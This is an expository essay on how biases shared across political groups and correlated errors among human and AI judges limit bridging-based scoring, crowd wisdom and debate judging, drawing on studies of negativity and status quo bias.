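Shared bias does less damage when it is the same for all arguments. Suppose judges on both sides are too impressed by fluent prose, and every debater writes equally fluently. If this adds 0.10 to every rating, each argument's average and minimum also rise by 0.10, so the ranking doesn't change. B beat A only because B's shared bias was larger.

The ranking by product is less stable under a shared bias. Suppose the groups rate one argument at 0.45 and 0.35, and another at 0.70 and 0.20. The products are 0.158 and 0.140, so the less divisive argument ranks higher. If a shared bias adds 0.25 to all four ratings, the products become 0.420 and 0.428, and the more divisive argument ranks higher. The order changes because disagreement lowers the product by a smaller proportion when all the ratings are high.

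A uniform bias also matters when a platform compares scores with a fixed threshold. Under Twitter's old 84% rule, a note that deserved a score of 78% would have passed if a shared bias had raised its score by ten percentage points.

Community Notes is better protected against this, because the general level and the raters' leniency can absorb part of a bias that affects every note, though not all of it. Wojcik and colleagues apply the same squared penalty to the general level, the rater intercepts and the note intercepts. The total penalty is therefore smallest when the extra approval is spread evenly over all three. A uniform bias of 0.10 would raise each note's intercept by about 0.03, enough to lift a note from 0.38 over the threshold of 0.40.

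The most important biases in a debate are probably not uniform. Debaters choose how grim or how long to make an argument, so the amount of bias will differ between them.

### A bias that only some groups share

Many biases are stronger in one group than in another. If a sad story adds 0.3 to ratings on the left and 0.1 on the right, the shared bias in the model is 0.2 and the lean is 0.1. Averaging the two groups removes the lean but leaves the shared bias of 0.2.

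The effect on the minimum is harder to predict because it depends on which group liked the argument less to begin with. If both groups would have given the same rating without the story, the right's rating becomes the minimum, and the story raises the minimum by only 0.1. But suppose the argument also leans to the right, so that without the story the left would have rated it 0.4 and the right 0.6. With the story, both groups rate it 0.7, so the minimum rises by the full 0.3. A debater scored by the minimum therefore has most to gain from whatever bias is strongest in the group that would otherwise rate the argument lower.

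With more than two groups, a single group without the bias can make a large difference. Suppose three of four groups have a bias of 0.25 and the fourth has none. The average keeps three-quarters of the bias, or 0.1875. If all four groups would otherwise have given the same rating, the minimum removes the bias entirely, because the fourth group's rating hasn't changed. The product's effect is much closer to the average's. If the unbiased rating is 0.5, the four ratings become 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and their product is the same as if every group had given about 0.68.

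How well the minimum protects against a bias also depends on how highly the unbiased group rates the argument. Suppose that group rates it at 0.6, while the other three would rate it at 0.4 without the bias and 0.65 with it. The bias raises those three ratings by 0.25 and the minimum by 0.20, from 0.4 to 0.6. The unbiased group can only hold the minimum down to its own rating, so it gives little protection when it already rates the argument higher than the others would without the bias.

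Whether a bias counts as shared therefore depends partly on how the organizer defines the groups. If the fourth group's members are scattered among the other three, the group averages hide their lower ratings. A model with one political axis has the same weakness. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes about Ukraine and Russia averaged only 0.08 on the left–right axis but −0.20 on a second axis, trust in institutions.

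### What the designers of bridging said

Truong and colleagues explain the Community Notes algorithm as a process of elimination. In the model, a note can receive many "helpful" ratings because its raters are lenient, because they share its viewpoint, or because it really is helpful. If the raters have diverse viewpoints, some will overestimate the note and others will underestimate it, so these errors tend to cancel. If the raters also aren't especially lenient, then "this note must be truly helpful".

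The elimination is valid if those three explanations are the only ones, but shared bias is a fourth. Raters with opposite politics and ordinary standards might all like a note because it confirms something they wrongly believe, and then none of them would underestimate it. Truong and colleagues were describing the algorithm's logic, and most of their paper is about how it goes wrong, though their simulations left out this failure.

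Wojcik and colleagues came close to identifying this problem when they introduced the algorithm. They warned that large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful if it fitted what they already believed. Their solution was to look for notes that appeal beyond the people already inclined to agree. This deals with a false belief that is common on one side, but not one that is common on both, because then there is nobody on the other side to object.

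Early advocates of bridging hoped it might also help with accuracy. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) took Twitter's pilot as a sign that "bridging may even help identify misinformation". He cited research in which ratings from enough participants came fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers. The objections he answered were mostly about whether a ranking system could be neutral, who had the right to choose it, and whether it might stifle activism, and none concerned a prejudice common to both sides.

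A year later, Ovadya and Thorburn did raise that possibility, writing that some people on the left and some on the right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Such a prejudice bridges the two sides, but it "is not a desirable form of bridging". They concluded that bridging may be "too neutral a goal", and that designers may need to constrain the kinds of bridging they promote. They gave a similar warning about settings where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding, although they thought the two went together fairly well in Community Notes.

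This was a caveat and not a fatal objection partly because they wanted to increase understanding and trust between opposed groups, and didn't present bridging as a test of truth. In a list of common misunderstandings in their earlier draft, Ovadya and Thorburn note that approval from diverse people requires only positive feeling, not agreement about the facts, and that puppy videos might win approval from all sides without improving political discussion. A platform that wants people to get on better might be content with more puppy videos, but for someone who uses the score to train debaters, they are a distortion, just like the sad story in argument B.

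The example of prejudice also shows why the choice of groups matters. Suppose an argument for the rent cap blames high rents on a minority who make up 5% of both the left and the right. The other 95% on each side rate it 0.25 too high, while the minority rate it 0.25 too low. Each side's average is then 0.225 too high, so almost all of the bias remains. If the organizer treats the minority as a third group and uses the lowest group average as the score, the minority's low rating becomes the score. But the organizer has to know in advance that this minority needs its own group. A split based on the main political division won't reveal that if everyone on the panel votes alike except for a scattered 5%.

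Ovadya and Thorburn didn't specify what their additional constraints should be, and listed this as an open problem for the field. A platform might, for example, exclude posts that demean a protected group before it computes any score. Someone would then have to decide what counts as demeaning, and couldn't do so by asking whether both sides approve of a post, since in their example both sides approve of the demeaning posts.

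## How much do more judges help when their errors are correlated?

Adding judges removes nearly all of the error that each makes alone, but none of the error that they all share. Most panels have both kinds, so how much a bigger panel helps depends on how much of their error is shared.

The best-known success of a large panel is a guessing competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton analysed 787 of the guesses and reported that the median was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and that the true weight and the mean guess were both 1,197.

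The individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If the guesses were centred on the true weight and their errors were unrelated, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by 62/√787, or about 2 pounds. But if the ox had stood on a slope that made it look 50 pounds heavier to everyone, the mean would have been about 50 pounds too high, and a million more guesses wouldn't have helped.

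Galton thought the conditions were favourable because the fee deterred jokers, the prizes encouraged effort, and the judgments were "unbiassed by passion". Few people have strong feelings about the weight of an ox, so the competition is a poor guide to how people would judge rent caps.

It is also a single case. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators (2022)* notes that much of the evidence for crowd wisdom consists of anecdotes like this one, and that a median can easily look better than it is. If the true value is above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, so it beats about half the crowd no matter how wrong the crowd is.

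The median protects against wild guesses. As Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, a few visitors could have written zero or a million pounds without changing Galton's result. But an error that shifts every guess by 50 pounds shifts the median by the same amount.

### What a panel's error consists of

Researchers who combine the predictions of several machine-learning models worked out how the errors of a group add up. The result comes from Ueda and Nakano in 1996, and *DICE* (2021) gives it in a convenient form. If N judges rate many arguments and the organizer averages their ratings, then

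expected squared error = (average bias)² + (average variance)/N + (1 − 1/N) × (average covariance)

A judge's error is the rating minus the argument's merit. Bias is the average error over the arguments, such as the extra 0.10 that a judge gives to anything in fluent prose. Variance measures how much one judge's error changes from argument to argument, and covariance measures how far two judges' errors rise and fall together. Only the variance term shrinks towards zero as the number of judges, N, grows, so a very large panel is left with the squared bias plus the covariance.

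The shared bias b contributes to both remaining terms. If features such as sad stories and fluent prose add 0.10 to the average argument, that 0.10 counts as bias in this formula. But they add more to some arguments than to others, such as 0.25 to argument B, and this variation counts as covariance because it affects all the judges at once. Covariance matters more for ranking arguments, because a uniform bias doesn't change the order of the averages.

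Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1994 how much averaging reduces the squared error on a single argument. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the squared error of the average rating equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their ratings. Suppose two judges rate B, whose merit is 0.45, at 0.60 and 0.80. Their squared errors are 0.0225 and 0.1225, which average 0.0725. The panel's average rating is 0.70, which has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.01, is the variance of the ratings, because each judge differs from the panel's average by 0.10.

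By this measure, the average rating is never worse than a typical judge's rating, and it is better only to the extent that the judges disagree. If both judges had rated B at 0.70, averaging would not have helped.

A panel therefore needs judges whose errors differ. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) expresses the useful diversity among numerical estimators in terms of the covariance between their outputs. Judges who differ in age, job and party don't provide this kind of diversity if the same stories mislead them by the same amounts.

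### The effective number of judges

The formula becomes simpler if every judge's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation, ρ. The covariance is then ρσ², and the variance of the panel's average error is

σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

For independent judges, ρ is zero and this is just σ²/N. So we can ask how many independent judges would have the same variance as the correlated panel. The answer is the effective number of judges:

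effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With ρ = 0.2, a panel of 100 judges is equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent judges. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than 5 independent judges.

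| Judges | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2 when error they all share accounts for a fifth of the variance and the rest is peculiar to each judge. At that level, going from 10 judges to 100 adds the equivalent of only 1.2 independent judges. Reducing the correlation from 0.2 to 0.05 while keeping 100 judges adds the equivalent of 12. An organizer should therefore usually look for judges who make different mistakes before looking for more judges.

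The organizer can't estimate ρ from the ratings alone, because the ratings don't separate merit from shared bias. Estimating ρ requires items whose merit is known from another source.

The effective number of judges also accounts only for variance. Any average bias adds to the error, so a panel equivalent to 4.8 independent judges has an expected squared error of bias² + σ²/4.8.

### More groups, or opposed ones

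Real panels don't have one correlation for every pair, because people in the same group tend to err together more than people in different groups. Suppose that each judge's error has three parts: a common part that affects everyone, a group part that affects everyone in one group, and an individual part. If the parts are unrelated to each other, and one group's part is unrelated to another's, then G groups of n judges have

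error variance = common + group/G + individual/(Gn)

For example, suppose the error that all judges share has a variance of 1, the error that each group shares has a variance of 4, and each judge's individual error has a variance of 9. The average judgment of two groups of 50 then has an error variance of 1 + 4/2 + 9/100, or 3.09. With ten groups of 10, the number of judges is the same, but the error variance is only 1.49.

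| Panel | Common | Group | Individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.09 | 5.09 |
| Two groups of 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 3.09 |
| Two groups of 500 | 1 | 2 | 0.009 | 3.01 |
| Ten groups of 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two opposed groups of 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

Making both groups ten times larger barely helps, because almost all of the remaining error is shared by all judges or by the members of one group. Adding groups helps a lot at first, but the total variance can't fall below 1, the variance of the error that all judges share.

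Cross-group scoring relies on the case in the last row, where the two groups' leans cancel completely. Two exactly opposed groups therefore do better than ten unrelated ones, because averaging unrelated groups reduces their group errors without removing them. This is an advantage of choosing political rivals over, say, people from two randomly chosen towns.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) find more generally in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a crowd outperforms its individual members most when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. They compare this to an investor who hedges by holding an asset that does well when the others do badly. So adding a less skilled judge to a panel can sometimes help more than adding a more skilled one, if the less skilled judge's errors offset everyone else's.

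Rivals are rarely exact opposites, however. If the two groups' errors have correlation r, the group term in this example is 4 × (1 + r)/2. When r = −0.5, the group term is 1 and the panel's total is 2.09. The two groups do better than ten unrelated groups only if r is below −0.8. The part of the groups' errors that doesn't cancel counts as shared bias.

Differences between groups can also reduce a constant bias. Wood and colleagues show that averaging models of a single type does not change their bias, while averaging models of different types can lower it. Suppose one group rates every argument 3 points too high and the other 1 point too high. Their squared biases are 9 and 1, which average 5, but the average of the two groups' ratings is only 2 points too high, for a squared bias of 4. If both groups rated every argument 2 points too high, averaging their ratings would not reduce the bias.

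### Why a huge majority can still be wrong

Judges who vote for a winner instead of giving ratings face a similar limit. The traditional argument for trusting a large majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under those conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

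The convergence is fast. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 100,000 voters has a probability of about 0.99999999987 of being right. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the theorem's assumptions, because that accuracy would make large democracies practically infallible on any yes-or-no question of fact.

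They mostly blame the assumption of independence. If a government asked a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession was coming, and kept them from talking to one another, their answers would still be correlated. Published figures that made the banks look healthier than they were would mislead most of the economists at once, and so would a faulty theory they had all learned. Even weather that gave people headaches could make their answers correlated. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Jury Theorems* makes the same point about secret ballots, which stop voters from influencing each other but don't stop them from sharing evidence, concepts and surroundings.

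The assumptions of Condorcet's theorem may still fail when we consider one set of circumstances at a time. Once we fix the evidence, the theories and the weather, the remaining differences between the economists' answers may well be independent. But we can no longer safely assume that each economist is more likely to be right than wrong, because in some circumstances the evidence is misleading and most sensible people will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

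Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace the assumption of constant competence with a weaker one. Voters may do worse than a coin toss on some problems, provided that problems on which they beat it by a given margin are at least as common as problems on which they fall short by the same margin. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but as a group grows, its reliability approaches the share of problems on which voters tend to be right.

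Suppose that on 80% of questions the evidence favours the truth, and each judge has a 70% chance of answering correctly. On the other 20% the evidence misleads most people, and each judge has only a 30% chance. One judge is right 62% of the time overall, and a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time. A majority of 101 is right 80% of the time, and so is a majority of a million, because both are right on nearly every question where the evidence favours the truth and wrong on nearly every misleading one.

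Adding judges can even make the majority less accurate if the weaker assumption fails. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of the problems are easy, with each voter 99% likely to be right, and half are slightly misleading, with each voter 49% likely to be right. A single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority in a very large group is right only about half the time, because its chance of being right on the misleading problems falls from 49% to almost zero.

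Dietrich and List extend the theorem from yes-or-no votes to the median of numerical estimates and get the same result. Larger groups do better on matters where people tend to be competent, but their reliability stays below 1 because circumstances may be misleading.

Requiring a majority in each of two rival groups catches mistakes that only one group makes, so the reliability of their agreement depends on how many mistakes they share. Suppose both groups are very large and 20% of questions are misleading. If each misleading question misleads only one group, every agreed verdict is correct. If half of the misleading questions mislead only one group and the rest mislead both, the groups agree on 90% of questions and are right on 80 of every 90, or 89%. If all the misleading questions mislead both groups, the groups always agree and are right 80% of the time, no better than a single large panel.

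### A crowd that kept betting on the favourites

Sports bettors are a clear example of a crowd with a shared bias. A point spread is a handicap. If it is 7 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 7. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports a season-long experiment in which fans wagered over $20,000 on National Football League games. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, so underdogs were the better bets. The crowd still chose favourites more often, even when the bettors knew about this disadvantage.

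The bias grew as bettors gained experience over the season, although they could see the result of every game. The researchers attribute this to people explaining their wins and losses in ways that reinforced going with their intuition. Judges in the rent debate might do no better, since they would never find out who was right.

Changing the question helped much more. When the fans predicted the point difference instead of choosing a side against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. A plausible reason is that choosing a side tempts people to answer the easier question of which team is better, whereas estimating the margin makes them think about how much better.

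The experiment therefore suggests that shared bias depends on the task as well as on the people. Judges asked "How convincing is this argument?" might share a reaction to a sad story that they wouldn't have if asked "How many flats would builders put up under this cap?" But a debate about values can't consist entirely of questions like the second, and changing the question could introduce a different shared bias.

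### Why a biased crowd can still beat its members

Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the betting data and reached a more favourable conclusion about crowds. They call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. By that standard, the crowd was wise in every condition of the experiment, even though its members were biased and its estimates weren't especially accurate.

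More generally, they find that combining judgments is almost always better than relying on the member who seems best, unless one can identify the best member with certainty. Combining judgments may not reduce the bias, but it reduces variance, while relying on one person reduces neither.

The two conclusions are compatible, because averaging and voting treat a shared bias differently. Suppose fans overestimate the favourite's margin by 3 points on average, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points around that average. One fan's expected squared error is 9 + 144 = 153. If the fans' deviations from that average are independent, averaging 100 estimates reduces the expected squared error to 9 + 1.44, or about 10.4, even though the bias hasn't changed.

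Suppose the favourite will fall 1 point short of beating the spread. The fans' estimates are centred 2 points above the spread, so about 57% of them choose the favourite. An individual fan therefore makes the wrong bet about 57% of the time, but the majority of a thousand fans makes it almost every time. With the same bias, the average of the fans' estimates is more accurate than one fan's estimate, but their majority vote is less accurate than one fan's vote.

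This is a reason to collect ratings from judges where possible, instead of asking only who won. Ratings still contain the shared bias, but they avoid turning a slight common preference into a near-certain verdict. They also show how close the judges thought the arguments were.

Letting judges see each other's answers can make their errors more correlated, which reduces the benefit of having a panel. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see others' estimates gave more similar estimates themselves, and the crowd's performance could suffer. A debate organizer can remove this source of correlation by collecting ratings privately, but judges who have read the same sad story will still react to it in similar ways.

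### AI judges often make the same mistakes

Developers can build very large panels of AI judges cheaply, so it matters a lot how correlated the models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this with more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

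Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and human test-takers would choose it too. The agreement is still a problem for someone assembling a panel, because the panel is meant to catch tempting mistakes.

Choosing judges from different companies only partly avoids correlated errors. Models from the same company had more correlated errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In an extreme case, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If the general pattern continues, better AI judges will make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

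In the part of the study closest to rating arguments, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If every pair had that correlation, no panel, however large, would be worth more than 1/0.65, or about 1.5, independent judges. That limit is probably too low, because the researchers measured every model's error against the same human rating, so a mistake in that rating would look like an error that all the models shared.

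Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that correlation puts a floor under the error rate of even an infinitely large panel, however cleverly someone combines its verdicts. They estimated an average error correlation of 0.55 among 12 models that answered medical questions. With that correlation, models that are each right 75% of the time would still give a wrong verdict about 18% of the time as an unlimited panel. (Their ρ describes hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, so one can't put it directly into the formula for the effective number.)

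Mixing models from different families helped a little. Error correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. With five models, a selection method that accounted for these correlations had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for choosing models by accuracy alone.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can score below the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

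Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. This is true if one already knows which model is best, but the vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 0.75. The rent debate has no answer key to identify the best judge, so a panel might still be the better choice, though it would be much less reliable than 15 independent judges.

Asking one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of up to 30 copies of the same small open model make rough numerical estimates in subjects such as geography and physics. Errors that the copies shared accounted for about 87% of the squared error. Averaging could reduce only the rest, and it lowered the typical error by about 6%. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference answer rose from 31.6% with one copy to 33.4% with 30. A team of five different models did better than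 any of its members on these problems.

One simple way to build a politically balanced panel is to tell half the copies of a model to judge as left-leaning people and half as right-leaning people. Some debate experiments already give AI judges such personas. The instructions may well change what the copies approve of, and so produce opposite leans that cancel. But it is much less clear why they would correct errors that every copy inherited from the same training, such as a false belief about housing markets or a preference for long answers. This is an inference from how copies of a model err, not a measured result about personas.

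In the earlier example with variances of 1, 4 and 9, two opposed groups of 50 people had an error variance of 1.09, because averaging reduced the individual part from 9 to 0.09. Suppose that 100 personas reproduce the opposed leans perfectly, but two-thirds of the individual error variance is now common to every persona. The common part is then 1 + 6 = 7, the individual part is 3/100 = 0.03, and the panel's error variance is 7.03. The scores from the two halves would look as balanced as those from the human panel, but the error variance would be more than six times as large.

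## Which biases do political rivals share?

In the example of the evicted tenant, a sad story adds 0.25 to ratings on both the left and the right. Real partisans may not react so similarly. Psychologists have studied how people respond to bad news, to proposals for change and to groups they dislike, but only some of this research compares the left with the right.

### Why a population average isn't enough

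A bias counts as shared only if researchers measure it in each group and find that it points the same way in both. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of left- and right-leaning judges, and a grim story raises its average rating by 0.15. Very different reactions could produce that average:

| Effect on the left | Effect on the right | Change in the average | Change in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
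| +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| +0.30 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.10 |

The last column assumes that the two groups would have given the same rating without the story. Only the first row shows a shared bias. In the third row the story is mostly a partisan appeal, and a debater scored by the lowest group rating would get a lower score by telling it. The average rises equally in every row, so you can't tell these cases apart from the average alone.

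The two groups can share a bias even if one has it more strongly, because they still have part of it in common.

Two groups can also share a psychological tendency without sharing a bias in this sense, which requires both groups to react the same way to the same argument. Suppose people on both sides enjoy attacks on politicians they oppose. An attack on a left-wing mayor will then please the right and annoy the left, so its appeal is part of the lean, ℓ, and averaging the groups cancels it.

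### Negativity bias

Negativity bias is the tendency to give negative information more attention and weight than positive information. The broadest physiological evidence comes from Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*. They showed BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents while recording their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so indicates arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative stories.

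The effect was small. When a story's tone became more negative by one standard deviation, the change in skin conductance rose by 0.042 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant in nine of the 17 countries. *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, a summary from the researchers' institution, the University of Michigan, also stresses how much individuals varied.

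*Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment with 97 people in the Netherlands. Participants watched two negative stories, about a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, and two positive ones, about gorillas returning to the wild and an 11-year-old film-maker. The estimated effect on skin conductance was 0.019, too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original result. Pooling the two datasets gave an estimate of 0.039.

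The Dutch participants also frowned more at the negative stories, but they rated the positive ones as more arousing (6.45 versus 4.76 on a nine-point scale). So how much people's palms sweat is a poor guide to what they will say about a story, including how they will rate it as judges.

Evidence also comes from what people choose to read. The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story by showing each one to a random set of readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word brought in about three more clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

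Among negative words, those expressing sadness increased clicks, those expressing fear reduced them, and those expressing anger made no clear difference. This is a reason to be careful about treating every unpleasant argument as an example of the same bias.

Because the headlines were randomized, the experiments are good evidence that negative wording causes clicks. But they don't show that political rivals share the bias, because Upworthy's archive has no data on individual readers. The site's audience may well have leaned left, judging by a headline about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage that said the Supreme Court had made "Millions Of Us" very happy.

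*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to passing the test. The researchers collected 95,282 articles from two left-leaning papers, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, and two right-leaning ones, the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*. They counted how many Facebook and Twitter posts linked to each article, and adjusted for other features of the articles. On Facebook, negative articles from the left-leaning papers got 70% more posts than other articles, and negative articles from the right-leaning papers got 122% more. On Twitter, negativity increased the number of posts by similar amounts for both kinds of paper.

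The Facebook figures correspond to effects of 0.531 and 0.799 on the logarithmic scale that Watson and colleagues used. The shared part is the average of the two, 0.665, and each side differs from it by 0.134. Even here, where the two sides differed most, about five-sixths of the right's effect was common to both.

This calculation treats all of a paper's readers as belonging to one political side, but some don't. People also share articles to condemn them, and Facebook's ranking may have promoted negative articles.

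A more serious problem is that the two sides were sharing different articles. Negativity increased posts most when an article was about the other side's politicians, and that part of its appeal is partisan. But negative articles about local news, global news, and family and home also got more posts, in at least seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform for each topic. These articles have no obvious partisan target, so their extra posts are better evidence of a bias that would survive a cross-group score.

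Clicks and shares measure attention rather than persuasion. Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, measured preferences directly. They described political candidates first in negative terms and then in positive ones, or the reverse, to test whether the negative description kept influencing people after the positive one. It did, including when participants knew the candidates' parties. In a debate, a grim claim might therefore keep some of its force after the opponent had answered it.

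On the other hand, *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* reports four field experiments, most of which used phone calls to recruit people to contact elected officials. Negative messages about a policy were hardly any better than positive ones at getting people to act. Debate judges only have to give a rating, which takes much less effort than contacting a politician, so they may be easier to sway.

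In the rent debate, the debater against the cap might use the bias by saying, "To enforce a cap, the city would need a register of tenants. Another city's register leaked, and a man used it to find and kill the wife who had left him." Left- and right-leaning judges would probably find this story equally upsetting. But one leak is weak evidence about how safely a city could keep a register, and it has almost nothing to do with whether a cap would help tenants.

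### Are conservatives more sensitive to threat?

Some political psychologists think negativity bias is one thing that separates the left from the right. Hibbing, Smith and Alford argued in *Differences in negativity bias underlie variations in political ideology* (2014) that conservatives tend to have stronger physiological reactions to negative things than liberals do, and to devote more mental effort to them.

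In an influential early study, published in 2008, Oxley and colleagues showed 33 images to 46 people in Nebraska. Three of the images were threatening, such as one of a spider on a person's face. Participants whose skin conductance rose more at the threatening images tended to hold more socially conservative views on issues such as abortion and military spending.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing this. In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020), Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues showed the original threatening images to 202 people in Philadelphia and found no link with ideology. Two looser replications, in the United States and the Netherlands, found none either. *Negativity Biases and Political Ideology* (2020), by Fournier, Soroka and Nir, compared people's reactions to news reports and images with their left–right position in 17 countries.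 It didn't find strong support for a link at any of its three levels of analysis.

Sweat may be a bad measure of how people think, so Johnston and Madson (2022), in *Negativity bias, personality and political ideology*, used five measures of behaviour in four national samples of Americans. They also found no consistent sign that people on the right have a stronger negativity bias.

The theory still has some support. Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025), in *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, reviewed 19 studies of threat sensitivity and conservatism and counted 11 in favour of a link, which they judged modest. This count treats a study of 46 people the same as one of 202, so it may make the link look more secure than it is. Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, also confirmed in 928 Dutch participants that conservatives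 have a slightly larger amygdala, a part of the brain involved in processing threats. But we can't infer from the size of someone's amygdala how they would rate an argument.

The most relevant evidence for the theory comes from questionnaires. Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher (2026), in *Being of one mind*, note that conservatives fairly consistently describe themselves as more sensitive to negative things, even though their bodies don't reliably react more. Conservatives may be more willing to report this trait because they value it. That would matter for a debate, because a rating is also a conscious report. However, in the final part of their research, a survey whose design they had fixed in advance, Arceneaux and colleagues found that negativity bias was unrelated to social conservatism.

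The left and right might still worry about different threats, though the pattern is unclear. *International study fails to find consistent relationships between conservatism and threat sensitivity* (Dolan, 2020) describes data from dozens of countries that showed few consistent links between people's politics and their concern about various threats. In any one country, a story about a burglary and one about a flood might still appeal to different sides, so a debater who wanted votes from both would have to choose the subject carefully.

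This dispute matters less for a cross-group score than it might seem. Suppose the sceptics are right that the strength of people's negativity bias is unrelated to ideology. If people have this bias on average, then the left and the right have it equally, and all of it is part of the shared bias, b.

Suppose that Hibbing, Smith and Alford are right, and a grim story adds 0.10 to ratings on the left and 0.20 on the right. The shared part of the bias is then 0.15, and a score that averages the groups rises by that amount. A score based on the lowest group rating rises by at least 0.10. The bias would stop being shared only if people on the left had no negativity bias, which with equal groups would require the right's bias to be twice the average. Their theory is only that conservatives react more strongly than liberals.

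### Status quo bias

People also tend to stay with whatever they already have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) demonstrated this in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* with a series of imaginary decisions. In one, participants chose how to invest a large sum inherited from a great-uncle. Some read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the investments on offer. Participants chose an investment more often if they already held it.

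Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found substantial status quo bias in university staff's real choices of health plans and retirement programmes. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans. The bias clearly reappeared in three.

Caution about change is often sensible, so not every preference for existing rules is a bias. Suppose a rent cap would bring a city benefits worth $10 million a year but cost $12 million a year to enforce. A judge who prefers the current rules for that reason is not biased, and neither is one who gives some weight to the risk that the cap would be hard to repeal if it went wrong. The bias is any preference for the current rules that remains after a judge has properly counted such costs and risks.

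The inheritance scenario separates the two fairly well. It told participants that the taxes and fees for moving the money would be insignificant, and the investments themselves were the same in both versions. In a real policy debate it is much harder to tell how much of the caution is justified. (The reversal test, which asks whether people would also oppose a change in the opposite direction, is one attempt to find out.)

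Experiments of this kind that compare the left and the right are hard to find, though it would be easy to run the inheritance experiment and report the results by party. The results from Samuelson and Zeckhauser and from Xiao and colleagues are averages over their samples, and by the test set out above, an average can't show that a bias is shared.

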